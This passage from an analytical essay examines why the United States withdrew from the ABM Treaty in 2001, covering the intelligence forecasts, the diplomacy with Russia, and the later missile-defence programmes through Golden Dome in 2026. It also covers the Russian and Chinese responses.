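Article III of the ABM Treaty allowed each party two interceptor sites, each with a radius of 150 km, one centred on the national capital and the other containing ICBM silos. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each and let each party switch once to the other location. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota but closed the site in 1976, and had no defence against long-range missiles for the next quarter of a century.

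Other articles stopped either party from assembling a national defence piece by piece. Article V barred the parties from developing, testing or deploying ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Under Article VI, they could not give other weapons, such as anti-aircraft missiles, the ability to stop long-range missiles. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the country and face outward. Article IX barred the parties from transferring ABM systems to other countries or deploying them abroad. The parties could continue research, and they could test fixed, land-based interceptors, but only at existing test ranges or at new ones they had both agreed on.

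The drafters expected conditions to change. Article XIII created a Standing Consultative Commission, whose duties included discussing changes in the strategic situation that affected the treaty. Article XIV provided for a joint review every five years. A party worried about a new missile power could therefore raise the matter with the other party before invoking the supreme interests clause in Article XV.

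McNamara had already argued in 1967 that missile defences would lead the other side to build more offensive weapons. For example, a government might believe that it can deter an attack only if 200 of its warheads would reach the attacker's territory. Against an undefended rival, it needs 200 that survive the first strike. If the rival builds a defence that stops half of them, the government needs 400, and the rival may then want more interceptors. In the treaty's preamble, the parties stated that limits on defences would be "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". Supporters also worried that in a crisis, a government with a modest defence might be more willing to strike first, hoping that its interceptors could stop the few missiles its victim had left.

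Opponents of the treaty thought that history had refuted this theory. Spencer (2001), in *Rolling the "Diplomatic Dice*," an article supporting Bush's decision, pointed out that the Soviet Union had about 2,000 strategic warheads in 1972 and 12,000 in 1990. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) argues that the treaty spared the Soviet Union an expensive competition in defences, where the Americans were ahead, and so left it more to spend on missiles. The figures show that limits on defence were not enough to stop the growth of offensive forces. They are weaker evidence for Spencer's claim that the treaty seems to have caused the arms race. Both countries were already putting several warheads on each missile, or preparing to, and would have had an extra reason to do so if the other had built a large defence.

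### The forecasts of 1995 and 1998

In November 1995 the US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint forecast to inform decisions about missile defence. The CIA's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995) considered 18 countries and judged that no country apart from the major declared nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile within 15 years that could threaten the 48 contiguous states or Canada. The agencies expected to detect any home-grown programme many years before deployment.

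This left out Alaska and Hawaii. North Korea was developing a missile that American analysts called the Taepodong-2, with an estimated range of 4,000 to 6,000 km. At 6,000 km, it could hit parts of Alaska and the far western Hawaiian islands. The analysts also described foreign assistance as a "wild card". If North Korea's programme was more aggressive than they thought likely and progressed faster than they thought possible, the country might have a missile with a range of 8,000 to 10,000 km as early as 2010.

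The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee said at a hearing a year later that some officials in the Clinton administration had used the estimate to justify deferring a missile defence. Some critics alleged that politics had influenced it. GAO (1996), the auditing office of Congress, found that the analysts had stated their main judgement with "100 percent certainty", which their own caveats and gaps in intelligence did not justify. An independent panel under Robert Gates, a former CIA director, also reviewed the estimate, but its work did not fundamentally change the agencies' conclusions. Congress then set up a second group, the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, under Donald Rumsfeld, who had been secretary of defense in the 1970s.

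The nine commissioners reported unanimously in July 1998 that North Korea and Iran could each inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. The United States might not know about the decision for several of those years. In some plausible cases, such as the purchase of a finished missile or a launch from a ship, it might have "little or no warning" before deployment. The commissioners made no joint recommendation on missile defence. They wrote that they had started with different views on how to respond to missile threats and still had them.

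The commission reached a gloomier view than the intelligence agencies mainly because it used a different method. Analysts usually began with what they could confirm about a programme and estimated how far it had come. The commission asked how much a country still had to do before it could fly a long-range missile, and whether it could buy or steal what it lacked. It examined what went into a programme, including money, foreign technicians and underground construction, as well as visible results such as flight tests. The commissioners acknowledged that this meant extrapolating beyond what the hard evidence clearly supported. They justified it on the grounds that the older method had run two to eight years behind the actual state of important programmes and had missed some altogether. For example, North Korea had deployed a medium-range missile, the No Dong, after what was apparently one successful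 test, when American analysts had expected a regular series.

The approach was reasonable for a country that hides its work and accepts unreliable missiles. Its weakness was that the central finding, "within about five years of a decision", depended on when the country made that decision. If nobody outside the country can observe the decision, almost nothing can prove the figure wrong. Rumsfeld told senators that September that North Korea could have made its decision four years earlier, in which case an ICBM might have been a year away.

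Thielmann, who had worked on such questions in the State Department's intelligence bureau, reviewed the finding five years later in *Rumsfeld Reprise*. He noted that none of the emerging missile states had yet flown a missile even half the minimum range of an ICBM, and concluded that the commission had been wrong about those states' intentions, the speed of their progress or both. He also objected that it had grouped nuclear, chemical and biological warheads together. Nuclear warheads are by far the most destructive, but they are also heavy, so a missile that can carry a small chemical payload across an ocean may be unable to carry a nuclear one. The 1995 forecast held up better than its critics had expected. By 2010 no hostile state had flown a missile that could reach the 48 contiguous states.

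### North Korea's launch and the 1999 estimate

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, did not accept the commission's main conclusion. In a letter of 24 August 1998, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Controversies* (1999) quotes, their chairman, General Hugh Shelton, wrote that they remained confident they would get the necessary warning if a rogue state developed its own ICBM. They thought such a state was unlikely to acquire one quickly and unnoticed through foreign help. They also believed that staying in the ABM Treaty was still in the national interest and that the treaty did not hinder the American development programme for the immediate future. Rumsfeld replied that the generals were describing a situation that no longer existed, because every country of concern was getting foreign help.

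North Korea launched a three-stage rocket, the Taepodong-1, over Japan on 31 August, a week after Shelton's letter. North Korea was trying to put a small satellite into orbit, but the third stage failed. The launch still changed the politics of missile defence. American analysts had for years expected a two-stage, medium-range missile, and they learned of the third stage only when it flew. This seemed to confirm the commission's warning about surprise.

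The Taepodong-1 was unimpressive as a weapon. *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999), the unclassified summary of the U.S. Intelligence Community's next estimate, judged that a converted version could carry only a light payload as far as the United States. About two-thirds of that weight would go on the structure needed to survive re-entry into the atmosphere, probably leaving too little for an early nuclear weapon. North Korea had not tested a re-entry vehicle either. Analysts were more concerned about the larger Taepodong-2, which most of them believed North Korea would probably test that year.

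US intelligence analysts now projected that by 2015 the United States would most likely face ICBM threats from North Korea, probably from Iran and possibly from Iraq, in addition to Russia and China. Earlier forecasts had focused on when a country would deploy a missile. The new estimate used the date of the first flight test, because a government might try to exploit a missile politically after one successful test. The analysts acknowledged that this change made the projected threat arrive a few years earlier. Some of them objected to the prominence given to missiles that countries "could" build rather than those they were likely to build.

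| Assessment | Main judgement | Point at which a missile counted |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence estimate, 1995 | No new missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states or Canada by 2010 | When operational |
| Rumsfeld Commission, 1998 | North Korea and Iran about five years from a decision, Iraq ten | When able to do major damage to any part of the country |
| Intelligence estimate, 1999 | North Korea most likely by 2015, Iran probably, Iraq possibly | At the first flight test |

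Some of the apparent growth in the threat between 1995 and 1999 therefore came from new definitions, but part of it was real. North Korea had shown that it could separate the stages of a long-range rocket, and Iran and Pakistan had flown medium-range missiles in 1998.

The 1999 estimate also gave opponents of a national missile defence two arguments. First, a hostile state or group could deliver a weapon by ship, truck or aircraft. This would be cheaper than a new ICBM and probably more reliable and accurate, and it would conceal the attacker's identity and avoid missile defences. The analysts believed governments still wanted missiles for prestige and to deter or coerce the United States. Second, the analysts expected countries such as North Korea to have simple countermeasures, including balloon decoys, by the time those countries tested their missiles.

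### Clinton's attempt to amend the treaty

In March 1999 the Senate voted 97 to 3 for the National Missile Defense Act, and President Clinton signed the final version in July. The act made it American policy to deploy, as soon as technologically possible, an effective system to defend the country's territory against a limited missile attack, and to keep seeking negotiated cuts in Russian nuclear forces. Clinton maintained that he had not yet decided to deploy anything. But deploying such a system would violate Article I of the ABM Treaty unless Russia agreed to change the treaty or the United States left it.

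Clinton tried to change the ABM Treaty. His administration planned to put 100 interceptors and a new radar in Alaska, which was well placed to defend against missiles from North Korea, and later to expand the system. John Rood, who worked on the subject in Bush's National Security Council, said at a Heritage Foundation event ten years after the withdrawal that Clinton wanted to amend the treaty in three phases, asking at each stage only for the changes needed next. Rumsfeld compared this to cutting off a dog's tail "an inch at a time", according to the transcript, *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal* (Haislmaier and Holmes, 2013). Rood thought the Russians had little reason to agree, since accepting one change would only lead to a negotiation about the next. He also believed they had judged correctly that Clinton would not leave the treaty if they refused.

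Russia did make one concession at a summit in Moscow in June 2000, when President Vladimir Putin agreed in a joint statement with Clinton that the spread of missiles was a dangerous and growing problem and that the treaty allowed them to consider changes in the strategic situation. Putin still did not accept the American amendments.

Clinton also faced opponents at home who would probably have rejected any deal he negotiated. In 1997 his administration had signed agreements with Russia and other former Soviet states. One set distinguished permitted defences against shorter-range missiles from the defences the treaty restricted, and the other settled which countries had inherited the Soviet Union's place in the treaty. Stephen Rademaker, then a lawyer for House Republicans, recalled at the same event how Congress obstructed both. Senate leaders held up approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention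 and of a change to a treaty on conventional forces until the administration promised to submit the agreements to the Senate, where the one on succession had no chance. In April 2000 Senator Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, said he would block any new missile defence deal that Clinton brought home.

Russia resisted the changes Clinton wanted, but Rademaker recounts with some pride that some of the treaty's American opponents didn't want it to adapt to outside missiles. His account makes it less clear that the treaty could not have adapted.

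On 1 September 2000 Clinton announced that he would leave the decision on deployment to the next president. The interceptor had missed its target in two of three attempts, and he said he did not have enough confidence in the technology. He also wanted more time to work with Russia and allies. North Korea had suspended its long-range missile tests in September 1999 while it held talks with the United States. The administration had been trying to halt North Korean missile production and exports since the 1998 launch, according to one senator at a hearing of the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee. The talks continued until Clinton's last weeks in office but did not produce an agreement.

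### The decision in 2001

Many of the people who took office with Bush had wanted to end the treaty for years. President Reagan had announced in 1983 that he wanted a defence against Soviet missiles, but the treaty restricted the tests it would have needed. Soon after the Cold War, the Heritage Foundation's *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense* urged the government to "Ban the ABM Treaty Now", arguing mainly that Russia and the United States were no longer enemies.

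Robert Joseph, who led the effort to leave the ABM Treaty on Bush's National Security Council, thought it essential to act before officials who favoured the treaty could organise. Within days of the inauguration in January 2001, the White House sent every department and embassy new talking points that called the treaty a relic of the Cold War. By mid-February Bush had signed a directive, "Transforming Deterrence", that made defending the country against small missile attacks central to nuclear policy. Also in February, a senior official in the State Department's intelligence bureau testified that, of the states seeking long-range missiles, only North Korea could threaten American territory with them that decade, and only if it ended its moratorium on missile tests.

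Bush had not yet decided to withdraw. In a speech in May he said the United States needed to move beyond the treaty. Rood asked his new boss, Joseph, what the phrase meant, and Joseph told him they still had to define it. It could mean amending the treaty, withdrawing in phases or withdrawing completely. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, preferred to make the smallest adjustments possible, and only when a planned test conflicted with the treaty. He believed much of the testing could continue in the meantime. As late as November he publicly favoured informing Moscow of the planned tests and staying in the treaty.

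Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, asked for a paper on the amendments the programme would need. Rood went through the treaty article by article. Article I would have to permit a defence of national territory instead of prohibiting it, Article VI would have to permit other systems to counter long-range missiles, and Article IX would have to permit transfers to allies. Because changing these few words would reverse the treaty's meaning, Rood and Joseph argued that amendment was unworkable, and Rice agreed.

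The paper fairly described what the new administration wanted, which included defences on ships and in space and cooperation with allies. But it did not show that every national defence was incompatible with an amended treaty. Clinton's first phase had called for one land-based site with 100 interceptors, the number the treaty already allowed. That would still have required an exception to Article I, but it would have kept the bans on sea-based and space-based systems, the possible future defences that worried Russia most.

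Powell's side arranged for American officials to brief General Yuri Baluyevsky, the deputy chief of the Russian general staff, on the tests planned for the American programme, to see whether Russia would agree that they did not break the treaty. Baluyevsky replied that the tests clearly would break it and that Russia expected the United States to comply for as long as it was a party. Rood recalled that Baluyevsky was right and that this had been "the very point of the activity".

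The two governments' accounts of their search for a compromise largely agree. Putin told the *Financial Times* that Russia had been ready to modify the treaty but that the Americans would discuss only how to leave it together. Boese reports in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty* that Rumsfeld, now secretary of defense again, mentioned a number of American proposals but acknowledged that "the better part of the year" had gone on seeking a basis for joint withdrawal. The Bush administration also did not want a long, detailed negotiation like those that had produced the Cold War treaties. Putin risked little by saying he was flexible while the Americans were asking for something else, and since they never seriously offered limited amendments, nobody knows how much change he would have accepted.

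The attacks of 11 September 2001 made it easier for Bush to leave the treaty, though they gave no new information about missiles. Any measure presented as defence of the American homeland became harder to oppose. Four days before the attacks, Democrats on the Senate Armed Services Committee had voted to cut missile defence spending and to require Congress's approval for tests that would break the treaty. They dropped the restriction on tests within two weeks. Russia's help with the war in Afghanistan also improved relations between Bush and Putin, which made a hostile Russian response less likely.

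### The notice of 13 December

On 13 December 2001 the United States sent diplomatic notes to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, giving notice that it would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. Some Republican lawyers had argued that the treaty lapsed when the Soviet Union dissolved, but Bush treated it as still in force and withdrew under its terms. The Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty, December 13* (2001) reproduces the text of the notes, including the reasons for withdrawal that Article XV required.

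In its note, the United States cited three developments since 1972. A number of states and non-state groups had acquired weapons of mass destruction or were trying to. Some of them had recently shown they were prepared to use such weapons against the United States. Several states were also developing ballistic missiles, including long-range ones, to deliver these weapons. The United States concluded that it had to develop, test and deploy defences for its territory, its forces abroad and its allies.

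The note did not name a country, a missile or a date. The second ground is also puzzling because it appears to refer to the September attacks, but hijacked aircraft are not normally counted as weapons of mass destruction, and letters containing anthrax had no connection with missiles. Only the third ground, missile development by outside states, clearly concerned the subject of the treaty. The United States made no accusation against Russia, so it could not have relied on a material breach.

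Bush (2001), in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, put more weight on terrorism and the end of the Cold War. He said the treaty made it harder for the government to develop protection against "future terrorist or rogue state missile attacks", and that the hostility between its original parties had gone. The second argument does not depend on outside states' arsenals. If Russia and the United States no longer needed to threaten each other with destruction, a treaty meant to keep both vulnerable had lost its purpose.

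Senator Joseph Biden, a Democrat, doubted that the threats Bush cited were serious enough to satisfy Article XV. He conceded that the question would make a "nice legal argument" but could do little to stop the president. Russia did not contest the American right to withdraw. Putin called the decision mistaken but said it did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to overcome a missile defence. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

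### The arguments for and against leaving

The best argument for leaving was that Article I banned a nationwide missile defence, regardless of whose missiles it was meant to stop. To protect all fifty states from even one North Korean missile, the United States had to get Russia's consent or withdraw. Advocates of defence wanted to do more than deter a North Korean attack, which the threat of retaliation might already do. Joseph feared that governments such as those in Pyongyang and Tehran could deter the United States from acting in their regions by threatening American cities. The 1999 estimate had attributed the same motive to them.

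This case was stronger for anyone who accepted the Rumsfeld Commission's finding that a hostile missile might appear with little warning. A defence takes years to develop and build, so a government that waited for proof of the threat would begin too late. Spencer added that the treaty prevented tests of the sea-based and space-based parts of a layered defence, so the United States could not find out whether they worked. Garamone (2001), in *Rumsfeld Says ABM Withdrawal Is Right Move*, reported that Rumsfeld had recently postponed some tests because they "bumped up" against the treaty. The tests would have used radars, including some on ships, to track long-range missiles.

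Opponents answered that the land-based system, the most advanced, could continue its tests under the treaty. PBS (2001) reported on the day of the announcement that the latest such test, the most complicated so far, had intercepted its target. The Cato Institute accepted that the United States might eventually need to leave, but argued that the government could keep testing and decide later, because a limited land-based system would probably not be ready until about 2010 and any rogue-state missile was also years away. Experts convened by the Arms Control Association made much the same case, adding that withdrawal might encourage China to build up its small nuclear force faster.

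Bush's references to terrorists may have helped him politically, but they added little to the case for missile defence. Critics pointed out that a missile reveals where it came from, and that a terrorist group with a nuclear weapon could deliver it much more easily by ship or truck than by ICBM. Biden and Senator Carl Levin noted that the Joint Chiefs ranked a long-range missile attack as the least likely threat to the country.

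The Cato Institute and Rood were closer on the treaty's practical effect than their conclusions suggest. Cato argued that the only reason to withdraw immediately was to pursue a larger, global defence with parts at sea, in the air and in space. The administration wanted such a defence. It also planned to start digging interceptor silos in Alaska in 2002, officially for testing, and the treaty did not allow a new test range without Russia's agreement. The treaty would therefore soon have interfered with Bush's chosen programme, though a slower one aimed only at a few North Korean missiles could have complied for some years.

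### How far outside missiles explain the exit

Judged by the questions the launcher example raised, outside missiles were a real reason for leaving the ABM Treaty but don't explain the decision on their own. The treaty forbade defences the United States needed to protect its whole territory from North Korea. Bush sincerely wanted such defences, and his administration started building them as soon as it was free to, so it is hard to call the threat a pretext. His case was much weaker on alternatives to withdrawal. He did not try a limited amendment, and he had not resumed the missile talks with North Korea that Clinton left unfinished, although North Korea was still observing its moratorium.

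The wish to leave the ABM Treaty predated the threat from rogue-state missiles. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official under Bush, told the Heritage audience that the administration rejected mutual vulnerability for reasons Reagan had set out decades before, although officials "didn't tend to highlight it at the time". Reagan had been thinking about the Soviet Union. People who held this view saw North Korea's missiles as further evidence for a conclusion they had already reached.

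Advocates of withdrawal had also wanted to leave the treaty under Reagan and the first President Bush, but both presidents had stayed in. The outside threat probably made the difference by changing votes in Congress. A defence against the Soviet arsenal had divided the parties for fifteen years, but after the Rumsfeld report and the Taepodong launch, 97 senators voted to deploy a limited defence, many of them hoping to keep the treaty too. Once both parties had accepted the goal of defending the whole country, supporters of the treaty had to show that Russia would agree to allow such a defence, and Clinton had failed to get that agreement.

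Events in the United States and Russia explain the timing of the December 2001 notice much better than North Korea's progress does. A president who opposed the treaty had taken office that January, the September attacks had quietened his critics, Russia had become cooperative, and the six months' notice would end just as construction was due to start in Alaska. North Korea's progress explains very little of the timing, because its last long-range launch had been more than three years earlier and had failed. Someone who shared the Rumsfeld Commission's belief that the next missile might arrive without warning could reply that visible progress was a poor measure of the threat. On that view, a government could leave a treaty over a weapon that no outside state had yet built.

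## What followed the ABM Treaty, 2002 to 2026

Advocates of leaving the ABM Treaty had promised rapid progress towards a working national missile defence. Critics had warned that Russia might stop cutting its nuclear forces and that China might expand its own, leading India and then Pakistan to do the same. A year after the withdrawal took effect, Boese found in *Missile Defense Post-ABM Treaty* that neither prediction had come true. He added that new defences and foreign reactions to them could take years to appear.

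### Interceptors in Alaska and California

In December 2002 Bush announced the first deployment of missile defenses. The main weapon was the ground-based interceptor, a rocket that releases a device to collide with a warhead in space. The Pentagon planned to put six at Fort Greely in Alaska and four at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California in 2004, and ten more at Fort Greely a year later. It also planned to deploy ship-based interceptors and Patriot missiles against shorter-range missiles.

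Boese pointed out that the treaty might have permitted much of this. It did not restrict defences against short- and medium-range missiles, so the ships and Patriots were legal. The first six Alaskan interceptors had begun as part of a test site, and State Department officials were unsure whether a new test site needed Russia's approval or only a notification. The test-site argument did not cover the ten interceptors planned for 2005. It was also rather weak, because General Ronald Kadish, who ran the programme, told senators that the Pentagon was "fielding an initial defensive capability that we will continue to test".

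The force grew more slowly than Bush had planned, according to *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

| Date | Interceptors in place | Plan at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 5, all at Fort Greely | 44 at two sites |
| Early Obama years | Fewer than 44 | Obama caps the force at 30 |
| 2013 | Fewer than 44 | Defense Secretary Hagel restores the plan for 44 |
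| November 2017 | 44 (40 at Fort Greely, 4 at Vandenberg) | Complete |
| 2026 | 44 | Replacement interceptor in development |

The ABM Treaty let each party have 100 interceptors, and the United States has deployed 44 since leaving it. Those 44 would still have broken the treaty because of where they are and how much territory they protect. But the first amendment Clinton proposed, for 100 interceptors in Alaska, would have permitted all but the four in California.

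Bush also wanted ten interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic, in case Iran built an ICBM. Obama replaced that plan with one based on Aegis, the US Navy's ship-based defence, which was better suited to the shorter-range missiles Iran had. Leaving the treaty did allow one important Aegis test, in November 2020, when a ship-launched interceptor destroyed an ICBM-class target. The treaty had banned tests of this kind.

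### Test results and cost

The Missile Defense Agency, the Pentagon office responsible for the system, counted 12 successful intercepts in 19 attempts from 1999 to 2021. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group that opposes the programme, counts eight failures in 19 tests. Some of the disagreement is over what counts as a success. In 2006 an interceptor hit its target a glancing blow but did not destroy it. The Pentagon recorded an intercept, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* scored the test as a failure.

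The early tests were also easy. In the first eight, the target carried a transponder that helped guide the interceptor, and the decoys were balloons that looked little like the mock warhead. Later tests were more demanding. Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat* covers the first intercept of an ICBM-class target, in May 2017. In March 2019 the Pentagon fired two interceptors at one such target (Wasserbly, *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says*). According to Janes, a defence publisher, an upgraded interceptor hit an intermediate-range target in December 2023.

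A rough calculation shows what such a record might mean in a war. Suppose each interceptor has a 60% chance of hitting, independent of the others. If the United States fires four at one warhead, the chance that all four miss is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. At four per warhead, 44 interceptors can engage 11 warheads. The chance of stopping all the warheads in an attack of ten is about 0.974¹⁰, or 77%. The real figure could be much lower, because a decoy that fools one interceptor would probably fool the other three.

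Estimates of the system's total cost range from about $63 billion (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *GMD*) to $67 billion (Farabaugh and Holmes, 2019, *Did abandoning the ABM Treaty make America safer?*, citing GAO). In 2000 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that Clinton's full plan would cost nearly $49 billion through 2015 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *The CBO's Missile Defense*) and that plan provided for 250 interceptors (CSIS, *The Evolution of Homeland Missile Defense*). These totals cover different years and use different prices, but the United States has clearly paid more than it expected for far fewer interceptors.

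Farabaugh and Holmes blame the rush to meet Bush's 2004 deadline, which left no time for proper testing. The Pentagon first planned to field a replacement from 2028, a schedule GAO called optimistic in 2024. After problems with a rocket motor, the Pentagon now aims for a first flight test in 2029.

### North Korean and Iranian missiles

North Korea's Taepodong-2, the missile that had worried American analysts in the 1990s, failed within a minute of its first launch in July 2006. The country tested its first nuclear device that October. It first flew an ICBM, the Hwasong-14, on 4 July 2017, and flew another on 28 July. On 29 November it tested the larger Hwasong-15, which appeared able to reach all of the continental United States. The Pentagon had installed its 44th interceptor earlier that month.

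After a pause for talks with the first Trump administration, North Korea resumed ICBM tests in 2022. It has since flown two solid-fuel ICBMs, which crews can launch with less preparation than liquid-fuel ones, and it displayed a third, the Hwasong-20, in October 2025. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that North Korea had ten or fewer ICBMs and might have 50 by 2035. SIPRI estimated that year that the country had about 50 nuclear warheads for missiles of all ranges. North Korea has fired its ICBMs on steep paths that come down in nearby seas, so it has not shown that a warhead would survive re-entry after a flight to America. It is also working on ways around missile defences. *How North Korea's newest 'hypersonic' missile could foil adversary defenses* (Panda, 2026) describes an October 2025 launch of a missile that may be able to manoeuvre past them.

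Iran had no ICBM in 2025, but the Defense Intelligence Agency thought it could use its space rockets to develop a usable one by 2035 if it chose to. Iraq's programme ended with the American invasion of 2003, and investigators found no missile there with anything close to intercontinental range.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1995: no new missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states by 2010 | Correct |
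| 1998: North Korea and Iran about five years from a decision, Iraq ten | North Korea flew an ICBM 19 years after the report; Iran had none after 27 |
| 1999: by 2015, an ICBM threat most likely from North Korea, probably from Iran, possibly from Iraq | North Korea was two years late; the Iranian and Iraqi threats did not appear |

The 1999 estimate was nearly right about North Korea, and the threat Bush cited eventually appeared. But the United States deployed its first interceptors 13 years before North Korea tested an ICBM, so it turned out to have had time to seek a limited amendment from Russia and to test the interceptor properly before deploying it. Nobody could be sure of that in 2001, although the Cato Institute had guessed it.

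### Golden Dome

On 27 January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger missile defence, soon named Golden Dome. The order called for space-based interceptors "capable of boost-phase intercept", meaning they could hit a missile while its engines are still burning (quoted in Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026, *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*). Like Bush's plans, it covers attacks by rogue states, but it also covers attacks by "peer" and "near-peer" adversaries, meaning Russia and China, which is the kind of expansion McNamara had warned of in 1967.

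The Pentagon's public plan is more modest than the order. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said it would prioritise attacks by a "rogue nation" and surprise strikes on national leaders. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), a first stage would link existing systems by 2028, and a second would add new technology by 2035. In March, Guetlein had put the cost at $185 billion over ten years.

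CBO estimates that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon has not published its design, so CBO assumed one with 7,800 armed satellites that could together stop about ten ICBMs launched almost at once. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes CBO's explanation of why so many are needed. An interceptor has only three to five minutes to reach a missile in its boost phase, so it must orbit at a low altitude. Satellites in low orbits move constantly over the Earth, so at any moment most are too far away to reach the missile in time. Each also lasts only about five years, so the United States would need roughly 30,000 over two decades. The satellite layer would cost $743 billion of the total.

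Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would still overwhelm the system. It also cites a cost estimate by Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, which ranges from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion depending on the design. Guetlein says outside estimates rest on wrong assumptions about a largely classified design. His own figure covers half as many years as CBO's and may leave out interceptors that the armed services buy from their own budgets.

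Golden Dome's future also depends on Congress. Trump requested about $17 billion for the programme for 2027, outside the regular defence budget. Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, reported in November that the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee had cut this sharply. The committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists $9.4 billion. The programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said it was still making progress with money from 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

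Space-based interceptors are the clearest example of a weapon the United States could pursue only by leaving the ABM Treaty. In 2003 the Pentagon hoped to put a few in orbit for tests as early as 2008, but it never did. Twelve companies passed a first round of ground tests in 2026, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

### Russia's response

On 14 June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II. The two countries had signed that treaty in 1993 to limit each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed warheads, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Ballistic Missile Defense Timeline* records. It would also have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. START II had never entered into force. The Russian parliament had approved it in 2000 on conditions that included American approval of the stalled 1997 agreements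 on missile defence.

Russia kept reducing its arsenal after dropping START II. Three weeks earlier, Putin had signed the Moscow Treaty with Bush, which committed each country to cutting its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. This cut was deeper than START II required, though the new treaty had no inspections of its own and let Russia put several warheads on each land-based missile. By February 2018, Russia had 1,444 deployed warheads under New START's counting rules.

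In a speech on 1 March 2018, Putin presented several new nuclear weapons and said that Russia had been working on such arms since the United States left the ABM Treaty. Most of them are suited to attacking a country with missile defences. The Avangard glider manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere, below the height at which the Alaskan interceptors work. Sarmat, a heavy ICBM, has the range to approach over the South Pole, avoiding radars that face north. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo.

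Putin's explanation is partly convincing. Russia would have had little reason to build a nuclear-powered torpedo if it had been confident that its ordinary missiles would always get through. But Soviet engineers had started work on gliders in the 1980s, in response to Reagan's programme, and Russia needed a successor to its ageing heavy missile. Putin was also speaking less than three weeks before a presidential election. The 44 American interceptors could have stopped at most a tiny part of a Russian attack, so Russian planners were presumably worried about what the United States might build later, a worry that Golden Dome makes easier to understand.

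### China's response

American missile defence was a more immediate problem for China, which in 2001 had only about 20 missiles able to reach the continental United States. At four interceptors per warhead, the 44 American interceptors could engage more than half of a force that size, and an American first strike might already have destroyed many of the missiles on the ground. The political scientists Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel found in 2015 that missile defence was among Chinese strategists' main concerns about China's ability to retaliate.

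Some of China's new weapons are consistent with this concern. By 2015 it had put multiple warheads on some of its older ICBMs, so interceptors would face more targets for each missile launched. In 2021 it sent a glider around the world in a test of a system that could approach the United States from the south.

American missile defence does not explain why China's arsenal began to grow rapidly when it did. The American interceptor force reached its full size in 2017 and has not grown since, whereas China's arsenal grew slowly until about 2020 and then more than doubled within a few years. Missile defence probably influenced the kinds of weapon China built and may have raised the number its leaders thought they needed. But they had other possible motives, including fear of American precision weapons, the risk of war over Taiwan and a wish for the status of a great nuclear power, and they have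 not published their reasons.

### An arms race postponed?

Boese found no country that had begun or expanded a weapons build-up because of the American withdrawal. Sixteen years later, Farabaugh and Holmes described countries racing to modernise their nuclear forces and to develop weapons that get around missile defences. They recalled a warning from General Anatoly Kvashnin, the head of Russia's armed forces in 2001, that the withdrawal would free several countries "to restart an arms buildup".

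Warhead counts support Boese for longer than critics of the withdrawal expected, since American and Russian deployed forces kept shrinking until 2018. The types of weapon that Russia and China developed are better evidence for a delayed reaction, because neither country needed a glider to reach an undefended United States. But if a reaction can take 15 or 20 years, almost any development in that time can be attributed to the withdrawal. Other possible causes also arose in those years, as Russia went to war in Ukraine and China became far richer. The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that missile defence changed what Russia and China built than for the claim that leaving the treaty caused them to build more.

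Golden Dome may be a better test, because it is a defence on a new scale. CBO thinks regional adversaries such as North Korea might respond with more long-range missiles or better countermeasures, and that Russia and China might also add missiles to be sure they could still overwhelm the system. Any Chinese increase would still be hard to separate from the growth China had already begun.

Supporters of missile defence see the same weapons as a reason to expand it. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) cites the Biden administration's finding that offensive missile threats had "accelerated greatly" since the first American defences. When an interviewer asked General Chance Saltzman, the head of the US Space Force, whether Golden Dome might be destabilising, he pointed to China's investment in hypersonic weapons. The weapons that Trump's order told the Pentagon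 to defend against include gliders that Russia and China developed at least partly to evade American interceptors.

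## Chinese missiles and the debate over the INF Treaty, 1987 to 2018

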